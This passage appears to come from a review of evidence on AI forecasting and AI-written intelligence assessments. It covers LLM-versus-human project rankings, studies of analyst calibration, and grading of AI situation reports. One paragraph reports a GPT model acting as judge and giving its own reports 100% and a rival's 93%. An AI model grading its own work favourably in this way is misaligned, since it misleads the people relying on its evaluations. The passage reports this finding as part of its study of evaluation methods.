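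Each model's ranking came from comparing every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual totals, and several others exceeded 0.60. Correlations for the human forecasters, who were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The best model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, and the best human forecaster about 60%.

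The 870 comparisons draw on only 30 project outcomes, so they provide less evidence than 870 independent comparisons would. With 30 projects, a rank correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.87. Csaszar and colleagues report that the models' lead over the people was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain.

The test measured discrimination, not calibration, so it does not show whether to believe a stated probability of 75%. Csaszar and colleagues did not score the models' reasons either. Success at raising money from enthusiasts within weeks is also easier to observe than whether a merger delivers its savings.

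### Intelligence assessments

Researchers have compared human intelligence analysts' forecasts with outcomes. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied the calibration of Canadian intelligence forecasts in 2014, and *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites their work as evidence that analysts are relatively good at strategic forecasting. Jeffrey Friedman's work on national security officials, by contrast, points to overconfidence. Both findings can be true, because analysts who write forecasts for a living have different jobs and practice from the officials who use them.

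Researchers have tested analysts more than they have tested the standards for good analysis. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that these standards came from the common sense of influential insiders and were never systematically tested for validity. They suggest that some current practices may make analysis worse. If they are right, following every standard could make an AI-written assessment less accurate.

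Tests of AI-written assessments have mostly measured the quality of the writing. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), AI systems analysed a simulated conflict between a red and a blue side. Three people and three LLMs graded the reports for accurate data analysis, completeness, practicality and layout. Layout counted for 20% of the grade, as much as completeness. A system that broke the work into steps and used tools scored significantly higher than a simpler one on several kinds of report, but the grades don't measure whether its analysis would have helped a commander.

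*Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025) tested AI-written reports for peacebuilding. On a checklist for relevance and completeness, two human experts gave a GPT model's reports 62% of the available points and a Llama model's 64%, but they preferred the GPT reports in 76% of direct comparisons. When the GPT model acted as judge, it gave its own reports 100% and Llama's 93%. An agency could therefore rank the two systems differently depending on who graded the reports and how.

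No published test seems to score AI-written intelligence assessments against later events. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in public-source intelligence work, covers no study of whether AI support makes decisions more accurate or better calibrated. It reports that LLMs could draft structured material for simpler stages of the work, but that none wrote acceptable reports on who was behind a complex cyberattack.

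Agencies may have run scored tests in secret. But an outsider reading an AI-written assessment of whether one country will attack another has to rely on the system's record on short forecasting questions, if it has one, and on checks of the assessment itself.
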